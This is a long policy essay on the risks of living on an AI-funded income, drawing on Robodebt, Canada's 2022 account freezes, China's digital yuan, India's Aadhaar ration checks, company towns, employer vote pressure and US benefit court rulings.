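Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government chose not to appeal, so no higher court considered the method in public. The government kept using it against everyone else. In November 2019, after a recipient, Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court, it conceded that debts based only on averaging were unlawful.

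In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible in 2017, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. That year the department had given a newspaper columnist details about a woman who had criticised it in print. Other recipients could see that complaining in public might expose their private affairs.

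The government had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. It cancelled the debts and refunded the roughly A$750 million it had collected. A class action settlement then added A$112 million in compensation, or a few hundred dollars per person. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence of what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, bringing total compensation to A$587 million.

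### Would a universal payment be safer?

Income management has affected few voters. The people it covers are equivalent to about 0.2% of Australia's roughly 18 million enrolled voters, and the Northern Territory elects only two of the 150 members of the House of Representatives. Most people under income management are also poor and live where few jobs would get them off benefits. Politicians elsewhere can look firm about alcohol and gambling without restricting many of their constituents.

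Germany has put similar controls on asylum seekers, who cannot vote. Since 2024, national law has expressly allowed local authorities to pay their benefits onto a card. Many authorities limit cash withdrawals to about €50 a month for each adult and block transfers abroad. Supporters want to stop recipients sending the money to relatives or smugglers, and hope that fewer people will come. As in Australia, some cardholders have found a way round the limits. In Germany, they buy shopping vouchers that volunteers exchange for cash.

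Governments are more careful with benefits that many voters receive. During the 2022 campaign, Labor suggested that the conservatives might put age pensioners on the Cashless Debit Card. The conservatives denied it and did not argue that the card would be good for the country's roughly 2.5 million age pensioners. But Robodebt also affected many people, and the government that ran it won the 2019 election. Robodebt's targets were scattered, and each was accused individually of a debt that could look like the result of their own mistake.

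A basic income that did not depend on earnings would rule out false debts of this kind, because officials would have no earnings to check, but it would not necessarily rule out restricted cards. In 2007 the government restricted even the age pension and family benefits in the communities it chose, while paying them as ordinary money elsewhere. A universal payment would therefore protect a minority only if the law also required the government to pay everyone on the same terms.

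Even paying everyone on the same terms might only extend the controls to everyone. Many voters might accept a ban on gambling with public money. To enforce it, the government would have to pay everyone through accounts that could block purchases, and it could later block more of them. This would be a simple kind of programmable money, whose issuer can control what it buys, where it is spent or when it expires. In 2020 the government was already working with large banks and the post office to build the Cashless Debit Card into ordinary accounts and shop terminals, according to Linda Burney MP's *Minister decides to make Cashless Debit Card trial permanent* (2020).

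The restrictions would matter more to people without wages. An Australian on the SmartCard who finds a few hours of work can spend those earnings on anything. If people lived entirely on an AI income and the government restricted half of it, they would have no easy way to earn unrestricted money.

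## Canada, China and India: control over accounts and payment systems

A legal right to an income is of little use to people who cannot access the account it is paid into. In 2022 Canada froze protesters' accounts for up to nine days without a court order, and its courts are still deciding which laws that broke. China has issued digital money that expired within a week, though only as small gifts in trials. In India, some poor families lost part of their food because of an identity check meant to prevent theft.

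### The path of a payment

Suppose a government owes a woman $1,000 on the first of the month. The money passes through several intermediaries before she can spend it.

| Stage | What happens | How the payment can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Officials send out a list of names and amounts | An official removes her name |
| Central bank | It moves money from the government's account to the banks | It holds back a whole bank's transfer, since it rarely sees individual recipients |
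| Bank or wallet company | It adds $1,000 to her balance | It freezes or closes her account |
| Identity check | A machine or clerk confirms who she is | Her fingerprint or document does not match |
| Shop | The shop's payment company asks her bank to approve the purchase | The bank or card network refuses |

The law that creates an entitlement mostly covers what the government owes the recipient, and usually contains little about what the recipient's bank may do once the money arrives.

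Most freezes have ordinary reasons. Banks block accounts that thieves seem to have taken over, and they must freeze the money of people under sanctions. During the pandemic, criminals claimed billions of dollars in American unemployment benefits under other people's names. Bank of America, which paid California's benefits onto debit cards, responded with an automated filter that also froze the cards of many genuine claimants. In 2022 regulators fined it $225 million for freezing those cards and for making it hard for the claimants to get their money back. An income paid to every adult would attract similar fraud, so its designers could not simply forbid freezes.

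### Canada's emergency order

In January and February 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions blocked central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, while others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since it took effect in 1988 (Bronskill 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). A police superintendent told members of parliament that police normally have to apply to a court to freeze someone's assets (openparliament.ca). The finance minister announced that banks could now freeze assets "without a court order" (The Logic).

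The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks, insurers, crowdfunding sites and payment companies to stop serving any "designated person", meaning anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in an assembly likely to breach the peace in certain ways, who travelled to one, or who gave property to help it. The order protected companies from lawsuits for complying, and those that failed to comply risked prosecution, so freezing the account was the safer choice when a company was unsure about a customer.

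Banks got most of the names from the federal police, the RCMP. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the RCMP gave them details of about 57 people and organisations, drawn from criminal investigations in Ottawa and records of vehicles parked downtown. The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) says the list covered "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and drivers or vehicle owners who would not leave, and that police never gave banks a list of donors. But the order also required banks to look for designated persons themselves. When banks asked how, police told them to "leverage the news" and use what they could find on social media.

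The appeal court puts the number of frozen accounts at about 257, while Isabelle Jacques, a finance official, counted about 280 accounts, credit cards and credit lines holding C$8 million, including C$3.8 million at a single payment company. Jacques also testified that banks began lifting the freezes on 21 February and had lifted all of them by 24 February (Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency, *DEDC Committee Meeting*, 2022).

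Jacques said the aims included cutting off money for illegal activities and dissuading people from joining them. The protests ended, but police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles that week, so it is hard to tell how much the freezes contributed.

The convoy was not an ordinary peaceful demonstration, and police seized 14 guns near one border blockade. However, the legal definition covered many more people than the police list. The appeal court pointed out that the rules applied to people who gave food or water to a peaceful protester while others nearby blocked traffic. These people could have lost access to their bank accounts, although there is no sign that police sought this.

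The people on the list got no warning, and the order gave them no way to challenge the decision and no exemption for rent or food. The freezes also covered joint accounts, because the government said protesters could otherwise have drawn on them. A public inquiry in 2023 accepted the government's case for using the Act. According to The Post Millennial, a partisan news site, the inquiry's head, Paul Rouleau, called the freezes "appropriate" but thought there should have been a clearer way to end them and that freezing someone's account because of a spouse's protest was unfair.

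It was also unclear whom a customer should blame. Jacques told the committee the government had frozen no accounts. The police said it was up to the banks to decide what to freeze (RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022)). The banks' association testified that freezing was "a legal duty" (openparliament.ca).

### What the Canadian courts decided

In January 2024, nearly two years after the freezes ended, the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Act. Judge Richard Mosley also held that freezing the accounts was a "seizure" and that the order violated the constitutional right against unreasonable search and seizure, as JURIST (2024) reported.

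The Federal Court of Appeal upheld most of this ruling in January 2026. It agreed that the government had exceeded its powers, but disagreed with Mosley about the freezes themselves. It reasoned that the right against unreasonable seizure protects privacy and not property, and that a bank reveals nothing about a customer by refusing to release their money. The court held that the government violated the right by making banks give customers' financial information to the police without a warrant.

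If that reasoning stands, this constitutional right would not protect an AI income from a freeze, as long as a valid law authorised the freeze and no one shared the recipient's data. But an older statute, the Canadian Bill of Rights, protects property from being taken without due process. The appeal court did not consider whether the freezes violated the Bill of Rights, because the two men in the case whose accounts had been frozen had not raised the point.

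On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. One of the groups, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, published *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), in which its director calls emergency powers "necessary in extreme circumstances" but also a threat to the rule of law.

### China's digital yuan

The digital yuan is a central bank digital currency (CBDC), an electronic form of a country's official money. The People's Bank of China designed it, and commercial banks distribute it through phone wallets. In a 2021 white paper, the central bank said the currency could support "smart contracts", programs that move money only when certain conditions are met.

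The best-documented restrictions come from public trials. In October 2020 the city of Shenzhen gave 200 digital yuan (about $30) to each of 50,000 people chosen by lottery. They had a week to spend it at about 3,400 shops in one district, and could not send it to anyone else or move it to a bank account. The city took back whatever they did not spend. Chinese cities have also used the digital yuan to protect customers who pay in advance. A tutoring company, for example, receives the money lesson by lesson, so parents do not lose all of it if the company fails.

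An expiry date on a gift meant to boost local shops does little harm, but one on a person's main income would prevent saving, and people without savings have less to live on if the government stops paying them. China does not seem to have put expiry dates on people's main income. The city of Changshu began paying public employees' salaries in digital yuan in 2023, and many employees moved the money to their ordinary bank accounts.

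The digital yuan also makes payments easier to trace. The central bank promises "managed anonymity", which lets people open a basic wallet with only a phone number and make small payments without giving their name. But Chinese phone companies must register their customers' identities, so the police could probably still find out who owns a wallet.

There is no well-documented case of officials using the digital yuan to punish a critic, but they have used older tools to do so. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. When customers travelled to the provincial capital to protest, officials turned the COVID-19 health codes on their phones red, which barred them from public transport and buildings. The city admitted this had happened to 1,317 people and punished five officials. In Hong Kong, banks froze the accounts of the opposition politician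 Ted Hui and his family in 2020, after he announced he was going into exile. Police said they were investigating him over money from crowdfunding.

These cases suggest that a government with few legal limits does not need a digital currency to cut people off from their money. A digital currency could still make restrictions easier to impose on many people at once, and harder to avoid if cash disappeared.

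### Digital euros and private dollars

The European Central Bank has promised that a digital euro would never be programmable money. The European Commission's 2023 draft law would also rule this out, but would allow automatic payments that users set up themselves, such as paying for a parcel when it arrives. The European Parliament voted in July 2026 to begin negotiations with governments on the law (European Parliament, *Digital euro*, 2026).

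A ban on programmability would stop the issuer from making euros that expire or work only in certain shops, but it would not prevent freezes. Banks and financial technology companies would distribute the digital euro, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*, and they would still have to enforce sanctions and check for fraud. The plan also includes offline payments from money stored on a device, which a bank would find harder to block. But the Commission would cap how much each person could hold, so people could not keep large savings this way.

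In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in January 2025 not to create or promote a CBDC, citing threats to privacy and financial stability. A later president could reverse the order. The House of Representatives passed a bill that July that would put a ban into law.

The same month, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins. These are digital tokens that a private company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. The act requires issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. The largest issuers could already do this, because their software lets them block any address that holds their tokens. In 2023, Tether froze $225 million that American investigators had linked to a fraud and human-trafficking ring.

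Stablecoin issuers can also freeze money under orders that courts later reject. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and the stablecoin issuer Circle froze tokens at the sanctioned addresses. Two years later an appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning some of the service's software.

People's wallets can therefore be frozen even if the central bank is kept out of them. If an AI company paid people in its own stablecoin, it would control both how much they received and whether they could spend it. The GENIUS Act makes this harder by requiring large listed companies outside finance to get special approval before issuing a stablecoin.

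### India's fingerprint checks

India has given more than a billion people an Aadhaar identity number linked to their fingerprints and eye scans. Many Indians need it to receive benefits, including subsidised grain from ration shops. The government sets each household's allowance, but a local shopkeeper hands out the grain and may sell some of it privately while recording that the household received it. A fingerprint check is supposed to prevent this.

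In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the idea in the state of Jharkhand. They randomly chose 87 of 132 subdistricts, where the government introduced the identity checks early. About 15 million people in these subdistricts received rations. The researchers compared the value of the grain the government sent out with the value households said they received. The difference, known as leakage, was roughly a fifth of the value sent out.

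The checks did not reduce leakage. A shopkeeper could still give a family less than its full ration after someone had scanned a finger. The average household received about as much as before, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, a little under a quarter of the total, received about 10% less.

In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut its next delivery by that amount. Leakage then fell sharply, but households also received less, apparently because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain passed some of the shortage on to them. For every 100 rupees' worth of grain the government saved, genuine recipients lost an estimated 20 to 35 rupees' worth. This estimate is less certain than the first result because the state made the change everywhere at about the same time.

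Jharkhand had also been cancelling ration cards it considered fake. The same researchers found that nearly nine in ten of the cancelled cards in their sample belonged to real households. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the state after her family lost its card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said the girl had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

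In an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh by the same researchers, fingerprint-linked smartcards for pensions and public-works wages reduced leakage without cutting people off. Officials kept paying people who did not yet have a card. They had also introduced the cards partly to make payments easier to collect, whereas Jharkhand's main aim was to save money.

A manual alternative to fingerprint checks has a political drawback, because someone must decide who may use it. If a ration dealer or local official can approve people whose fingerprints fail, those people have a reason to stay on good terms with the dealer or official. Letting people prove their identity at any shop or office would reduce this power, as would recording every refusal.

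### Safeguards

Requiring a court order would have slowed Canada's freezes, but probably not by much. Four days before the government invoked the Act, Ontario obtained a court order to freeze donations made to the convoy through a crowdfunding site. Jacques said the federal government could not use the same procedure, which belongs to the provinces. Court orders protect people less when judges hear only one side. In Nigeria in 2020, a court let the central bank impose a 90-day freeze on 20 accounts linked to protests against police brutality, without first hearing from their owners.

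Advance notice is often impractical, since a thief could use the warning to empty the account. A bank could instead tell the customer as soon as it froze the money, giving the reason and the name of whoever requested the freeze. Canadians whose accounts were frozen would then at least have known whether to complain to the bank or the police.

A protected minimum balance would do more for people who live on a single payment. Even people under UN terrorism sanctions can get exemptions for food, rent and medicine. When creditors obtain an order against an American's bank account, the bank must leave up to two months of any federal benefits paid into it. But that rule does not apply to orders the federal government obtains. To protect people who depend on the state, a minimum would have to bind the state as well. It would also need an exception for accounts whose ownership is in doubt, or a thief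 could keep drawing someone else's income.

Having several payment providers helps when one of them fails or mistreats its customers. A government that relies on a single company may struggle to replace it, as South Africa did with its grant payments. Competition would not have helped the Canadian protesters, because the order covered every bank. Canada also requires banks to open basic accounts for almost anyone, as the finance minister noted in an answer on openparliament.ca, but the order would have applied to new accounts too.

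Shops can accept cash without a bank's approval, so someone with a month's cash at home could have paid for food throughout the Canadian freeze. But cash can be stolen, and governments can cancel it. In November 2016 India gave a few hours' notice that its two highest-value banknotes, 86% of the currency by value, would no longer be legal tender, and people queued for weeks to exchange them. Cash savings give people time to challenge a freeze, but they run out and cannot replace a lost income.

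## Company towns: when the employer also provides housing, credit and welfare

The closest precedent for living on an income from a company is the company town, where one firm employed most of the residents and owned their homes and shops. Companies could pressure residents by evicting them or withdrawing credit and benefits, and some employers controlled how their workers voted. Workers had some protection because companies needed their labour and often had to compete for it. People living on AI income would lack that protection, and no leading AI company appears to have bound itself to pay them.

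### Pullman

George Pullman's company, which built and ran railway sleeping cars, put up a factory outside Chicago in the early 1880s and a town beside it that came to house about 12,000 people. The company owned the houses, streets, church, theatre and market hall, and sold residents their water and gas. The houses were better than most nearby, but rents were 10 to 20% higher and Pullman refused to sell any land, according to Macmillan's *Eugene V. Debs and the Pullman Strike*. Residents who lost their jobs could therefore lose their homes too.

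When a depression began in 1893, railways cancelled orders for new cars. The company laid off workers and cut wages by about a quarter on average, but did not reduce rents. For example, after a cut of a quarter, a man who had earned $50 a month and paid $14 in rent would earn $37.50. The money he had left after rent would fall by more than a third, from $36 to $23.50.

*Pullman's Palace Car Company*, the United States Strike Commission's report on the dispute, found that shareholders' dividends rose from $2.52 million to $2.88 million in the year to July 1894, while the wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million. Layoffs and the strike, which took up the last eleven weeks of the year, explain part of that fall. Still, the company could have afforded lower rents. When workers asked for them, it answered that wages and rents were separate matters, according to the commission.

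The workers went on strike on 11 May 1894. The American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, supported them by boycotting trains that carried Pullman cars, which disrupted rail traffic nationwide (Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*). The boycott gave workers at one factory far more leverage than they had alone, but it also led the federal government to obtain a court order against the union and send troops to Chicago. The strike collapsed. Pullman had refused arbitration throughout, and told the commission that wages were something "the company should decide for itself" (Pullman, in *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*).

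In August the governor of Illinois, John Altgeld, wrote to Pullman that a committee of residents had asked the state for aid. The residents told Altgeld that 1,600 families were starving and could neither find work nor afford to leave. The company had brought in replacements from all over the United States, according to the letter, which the blog Alter Destiny (2009) reproduces.

The Illinois attorney general sued Pullman's Palace-Car Company, and in October 1898 the state's Supreme Court ruled against the company, with three judges dissenting (*People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*). The company's charter allowed it to make and run railway cars and to own the land it needed for that purpose. Its lawyers argued that it needed to build a town to attract skilled workers. The court replied that private builders and shopkeepers would have come anyway, and called a town owned entirely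 by a corporation "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". The company had to sell the houses, which took about ten years.

The decision came too late to help the strikers, and it depended on the narrow wording of a nineteenth-century charter. Most modern companies may pursue any lawful business, so a court could not use the same reasoning to stop an AI company from housing people or paying them an income.

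### Scrip and evictions in coal towns

In the early 1920s, between 65 and 80% of coal miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, according to Boyd's *The Company Town*. Miners could generally keep their house only as long as they kept their job, and most leases let the company end the lease with about five days' notice. Companies used this power to evict strikers, and in West Virginia some evicted families spent the winter in tents. Some mine owners also kept out pedlars and deliveries from independent shops.

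Many companies gave miners scrip (tokens or paper credit) that the company store accepted. A miner who ran out of cash between paydays could draw scrip against his next wages. West Virginia University's *Economic Control* describes how some miners then had nothing left on payday and had to draw more. Like Australia's welfare cards, scrip restricted where people could spend their income, but the company that issued it also owned the shop. Large firms got round state laws regulating company stores by turning the stores into separate corporations, according to the historian Lou Athey.

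Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, found that miners were not usually in debt to company stores, contrary to the popular picture of permanent debt, and that these stores generally charged about as much as independent stores nearby. A mine that overcharged risked losing its workers to another mine. Boyd cites a 1922 government survey in which company store prices were 4.2% higher than those of independent stores in southern West Virginia and 7% higher in Alabama. Fishback also found that companies seldom let debts run for more than two weeks. He found that companies with unusually good sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid wages about 3.4% lower, so miners seem to have judged a town by its wages, prices and housing together.

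Boyd's own research suggests that this competition worked only over short distances. Food cost up to 15% less in the districts where the fewest miners lived in company towns. After adjusting for food prices, miners' incomes in Illinois were about 70% higher than in districts where company towns were common. If miners had moved freely around the country, gaps this large should have shrunk. Illinois miners also had a strong union, which probably explains part of the income gap.

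Fishback's evidence covers what miners earned and paid, not how freely they could speak or organise. A mine owner might charge fair prices and still evict anyone who held a union meeting. Moving to another mine would not help the organiser if its owner refused to hire union members. Even the economic protection depended on demand for labour, since Fishback found that conditions varied with how easily miners could find other work.

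### Ford's inspectors

In January 1914 the Ford Motor Company announced that it would pay its workers $5 for an eight-hour day, roughly twice what most of them had been earning. About half of this was an ordinary wage. Ford called the rest a share of profits and paid it only to workers whose way of life it approved of.

Inspectors from the company's Sociological Department visited workers at home. They asked about marriage, savings, debts and drinking, checked whether the house was clean, and sometimes questioned the neighbours. They disapproved of families who took in lodgers, and the company pressed immigrants to learn English. A worker who failed the inspection lost the profit share and had up to six months to change his habits or be dismissed.

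Ford paid this much because it could not keep its workers. In 1913 it hired around 50,000 people to maintain a workforce of about 14,000. After the raise far fewer people left, and many put up with the inspections because no other factory paid so well. The company wound the scheme down in the early 1920s.

The higher pay gave Ford its power over workers' private lives. A man who could earn $2.50 elsewhere risked half his income if he refused to let the inspector in. Unlike the Australian government, Ford could impose its conditions without a change in the law.

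### Company welfare in the 1920s and the Depression

By the 1920s many large American companies offered pensions, life insurance, medical care, discounted shares or sports clubs. Historians call this welfare capitalism. Employers wanted to keep experienced workers and discourage them from joining unions, and some also hoped to show that government welfare was unnecessary.

Workers could rarely enforce these promises. In 1898 a New York court held that the Solvay Process Company did not owe a former employee the money it had credited to him in its pension fund, because the credit was an incomplete gift. Many later pension plans stated that the employer could change or end them at any time, which left companies with almost complete discretion over the pensions even of people who had worked for them for decades.

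When sales fell during the Depression, many companies cut wages, dismissed workers and dropped benefits just when people most needed them. Employees who had bought company shares could lose their savings along with their jobs. Stuart Brandes's *American Welfare Capitalism* (1976) describes a system that workers had often resented and that unions and government programmes had replaced by about 1940.

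Sanford Jacoby argues in *Modern Manors* (1997) that welfare capitalism survived in a changed form. Companies with steady sales and few unions, such as the camera maker Kodak, kept their programmes through the Depression and later built them around the new public pensions. Brandes and Jacoby disagree less than they appear to, because the companies Jacoby studied were unusually secure. Company welfare lasted where the business was stable and managers still wanted to keep their workers loyal. An AI company might be just as stable, but it would have much less reason to care about the loyalty of people who did not work for it.

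### Landlords and votes in Chile

Employers can also use wages to control how workers vote. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) explains why this may cost an employer less than a political party. Employers often pay workers a little more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they work hard to avoid dismissal. The extra pay is a rent, and an employer who already pays it can use the same threat of dismissal to influence workers' votes.

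In Chile, many large estates had permanent workers called *inquilinos*, who lived on the landlord's property. They were poor, but better off than migrant labourers. Until 1958 each party printed its own ballot papers, and voters had to ask for the one they wanted, so landlords could easily find out how their workers voted. A law passed that year introduced a single official ballot and made voting secret.

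Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. In 1957, the right-wing parties that landlords favoured won about 6 points more of the vote where the number of *inquilinos* relative to voters was 14 percentage points higher. By 1965 this link had disappeared. The right's vote share fell by 30 points in municipalities with more *inquilinos* than the median, and by 16 points in the others.

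Because the study compared each municipality with itself, lasting local differences cannot explain the change. The link was also about as strong in 1949 and 1953 as in 1957, so it was not already fading. But over the same period the Christian Democrats, who appealed to rural voters, grew from a small party into the largest in Chile. Some *inquilinos* might have switched to them even without a secret ballot, though landlords could have stopped them much more easily.

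A follow-up study described in Bellemare's *Land and Politics* found that land prices fell by about 26% after the reform in areas where *inquilinos* were common, which suggests that votes had been worth something to landlords.

### Russian employers

A secret ballot does not hide whether someone votes or attends a protest. *Political Machines at Work*, by Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, uses two surveys to study Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011. Of 922 company managers in 15 regional capitals, 24% reported some political activity at work. This figure includes mild activity, such as lending a candidate a room, as well as endorsing a party and handing out campaign material. In a national survey of 1,600 adults, 25% of those with jobs said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted, and 11% said it had tried to influence which party they chose.

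People may not admit to an interviewer that their employer threatened them, so Frye and colleagues also used a list experiment. They asked people how many things on a list would affect their job security, benefits or pay the next year, but not which ones. Half saw three harmless items, such as their performance at work. The others saw the same three plus their decision to vote. The average count was 1.76 for the short list and 1.91 for the long one, which implies that about 15% of people thought voting would affect their job or income.

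Political pressure was more common where workers depended more on their employer. In towns with a single dominant company, an estimated 41% of workers had experienced it, compared with 20% elsewhere. Companies that provided benefits such as housing or medical insurance were about 8 percentage points more likely to campaign among their workers. Poorer workers were no more likely to report pressure than richer ones, so workers' ability to leave seems to have mattered more than their income. The companies and towns compared may also have differed in other ways.

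Many managers were probably under pressure themselves. An estimated 38% of state-owned companies campaigned at work, compared with 14% of others. Companies that sold to the government or received its support were also more likely to do so. An AI company that relied on government contracts and permits could come under similar pressure, so people who received an income from a private company would not necessarily be independent of the state.

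Later surveys by the same researchers in eight countries found that workplace pressure could raise turnout but also reduce support for the government among the wider public, who thought the pressure improper (University of Oxford). Voters who disapproved were a check on employers only where they could safely vote for someone else.

### An income without a job

Pullman's workers could stop production and miners could move to another mine, but recipients of company-funded AI income could do neither. They could boycott the company's products, but that would do little harm to a company that sold mostly to businesses and governments.

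Depending on several companies would be safer than depending on one. If five companies each paid a fifth of everyone's income, a person would still have 80% if one company cut them off. However, the companies would not compete for recipients the way mines competed for miners, because a recipient costs money and produces nothing. The companies might also all cut payments in the same slump. An equal payment from a shared fund, like Alaska's dividend, would at least prevent one company from singling out a critic.

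A company could also give assets to a foundation whose deed fixed who received the money and how much. Such a deed can protect recipients from the company's managers, but it can also bind them to the founder's opinions. In 1900 the chocolate maker George Cadbury gave Bournville, the English village he had built beside his factory, to a trust. The company could then no longer use the houses to discipline its workers, many of whom lived elsewhere anyway. But Cadbury, a Quaker, also kept alcohol out of the village, and more than a century later it still had no pub.

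The deed's wording would determine who could enforce it. Named beneficiaries of a private trust can usually sue trustees who withhold what the deed promises them. In the United States, enforcing a charity's purposes is mainly the job of a state attorney general, and a member of the public generally cannot sue for a grant.

### What AI companies have committed to pay

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once had a legal structure that could have sent most of its exceptional profits to a charity. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and any profit above the caps was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

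In October 2025 the company removed the caps and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares instead. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object. The foundation received a stake of about 26%. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi estimates that this stake is worth hundreds of billions of dollars less than the foundation's earlier claim. That estimate depends on guesses about future profits, and the shares are valuable even if profits never reach the old caps. But the caps would have mattered most if AI profits became enormous, which is also when people might need to live on those profits.

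The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for approving OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the foundation in control of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, thinks the most important concession is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions. These terms may protect the public in other ways, but they don't provide anyone with an income.

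The OpenAI Foundation has announced that its initial focus will be a $25 billion commitment to areas such as curing diseases (OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*). Its OpenAI shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)). It approved another $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 (凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026)). The foundation's board chooses which organisations and projects receive the money.

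Even if the foundation paid individuals, its present wealth could not support a country. Dividing all $167 billion among some 340 million Americans would give each of them a one-time payment of about $490. Paying out 5% a year would give each of them about $25 a year.

Other promises are voluntary or only proposals. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they can choose where it goes. Altman proposed in 2021 that large companies pay a tax partly in shares, which would go into a fund for all citizens. Researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, a contract in which an AI company would promise to give away a rising share of its profits once they reached a set fraction of the world economy. No leading AI company appears to have signed one. For now, these companies' legal obligation to the general public is mainly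 to pay tax, and legislatures decide how much of that becomes people's income.

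## Germany, South Africa and the United States: can courts protect an income?

If legislatures use taxes on AI companies to pay the public an income, a recipient who thinks a cut is unlawful can go to court. Courts have been good at making officials follow the law before stopping one person's payment, and have sometimes kept a whole payment system running. They have had much less influence over how much people receive.

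Suppose a woman lives on a state payment of $1,000 a month. A right to a minimum income would let her challenge a law that cut the payment to $300, if nobody could live on that. A right to fair procedure would require officials to give reasons and hear her side before stopping her payment, but the legislature could still cut everyone's payments. If she had paid into a pension for years, a court might also treat her claim to it as property that the government could not take without compensation, though this would do little for someone who had never worked.

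### Nestor's pension

American courts have refused to treat Social Security pensions as property in this sense. Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913, and he and his employers paid Social Security taxes from 1936 to 1955. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. It then stopped his pension under a 1954 law.

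In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Nestor by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a state pension differs from an annuity bought from an insurer because the amount depends on a worker's earnings record, not on the tax the worker paid. Congress had also expressly kept the right to change the programme. If pensions were property, the majority thought, Congress would lose the "flexibility and boldness" it needed as conditions changed.

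Congress still could not act in a "patently arbitrary" way, but almost any reason would do. The majority suggested the reason that pensioners abroad do not spend their money in the American economy, and said it was irrelevant whether Congress had thought of this. Nestor also argued that the law punished him without a trial. The majority replied that only "the clearest proof" of a wish to punish would be enough.

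Justice Hugo Black wrote in his dissent that people who pay for insurance expect insurance, not "flexibility and boldness". He accepted that Congress could close the programme to new members, but not that it could break its promise to people who had already paid. The majority had a good reason to let Congress adjust pensions, since nobody can forecast wages and lifespans decades ahead, and AI profits may be even harder to forecast. But Congress can balance the pension budget without the power to cut off deported Communists.

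Other rulings give critics of the government more protection than Nestor had. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped California from making veterans declare their loyalty to get a tax exemption. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), it struck down a rule that denied food stamps to households of unrelated people, which Congress had aimed at hippies. The Court held that a bare wish to harm an unpopular group was not a legitimate reason for the rule. An American government that openly stopped paying its critics would probably lose in court, though a critic might struggle to prove the motive behind a rule written in neutral terms.

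### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, welfare officials in New York cut off a mother of four after her landlady wrongly told them that her husband visited every night. She asked for a hearing but waited four months. By then she had lost her flat, and her children had lost weight and fallen ill, according to *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 article in the Michigan Law Review. She joined a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

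New York already gave people seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could appear in person only after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court held that this was too late, because people with no other income could lose "the very means by which to live" while they waited. It also thought that many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper.

Officials would now have to explain their reasons in advance and let the recipient speak, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer, though New York did not have to provide one. Someone who had not made the original decision would then have to decide based on the evidence and give reasons.

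Black dissented again, this time against the recipients. He argued that nothing in the Constitution required the government to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, and that the majority was writing its own idea of fairness into law. He also predicted that officials would investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything. That worry is reasonable for a means-tested benefit, but much less so for a universal payment.

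### Why Nestor lost and the New Yorkers won

Congress took away Nestor's pension by changing the law. He plainly fell under the new rule, so a hearing could not have helped him. The New Yorkers argued that officials had misapplied a law that still entitled them to aid, and a hearing could have settled whether the husband really visited.

In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same distinction to food stamps. Officials used to ignore 20% of a household's earnings when calculating its benefit, but Congress reduced this to 18% in 1981. For a family earning $500 a month, the income that counted against it rose from $400 to $410. More than 16,000 Massachusetts households received a general notice of the change that did not include the amount they would lose. The Court held that this was enough, because when Congress changes benefits for everyone, "the legislative process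 provides all the process that is due". Under this ruling, people who lose money through a general change in benefits have to defend it as voters.

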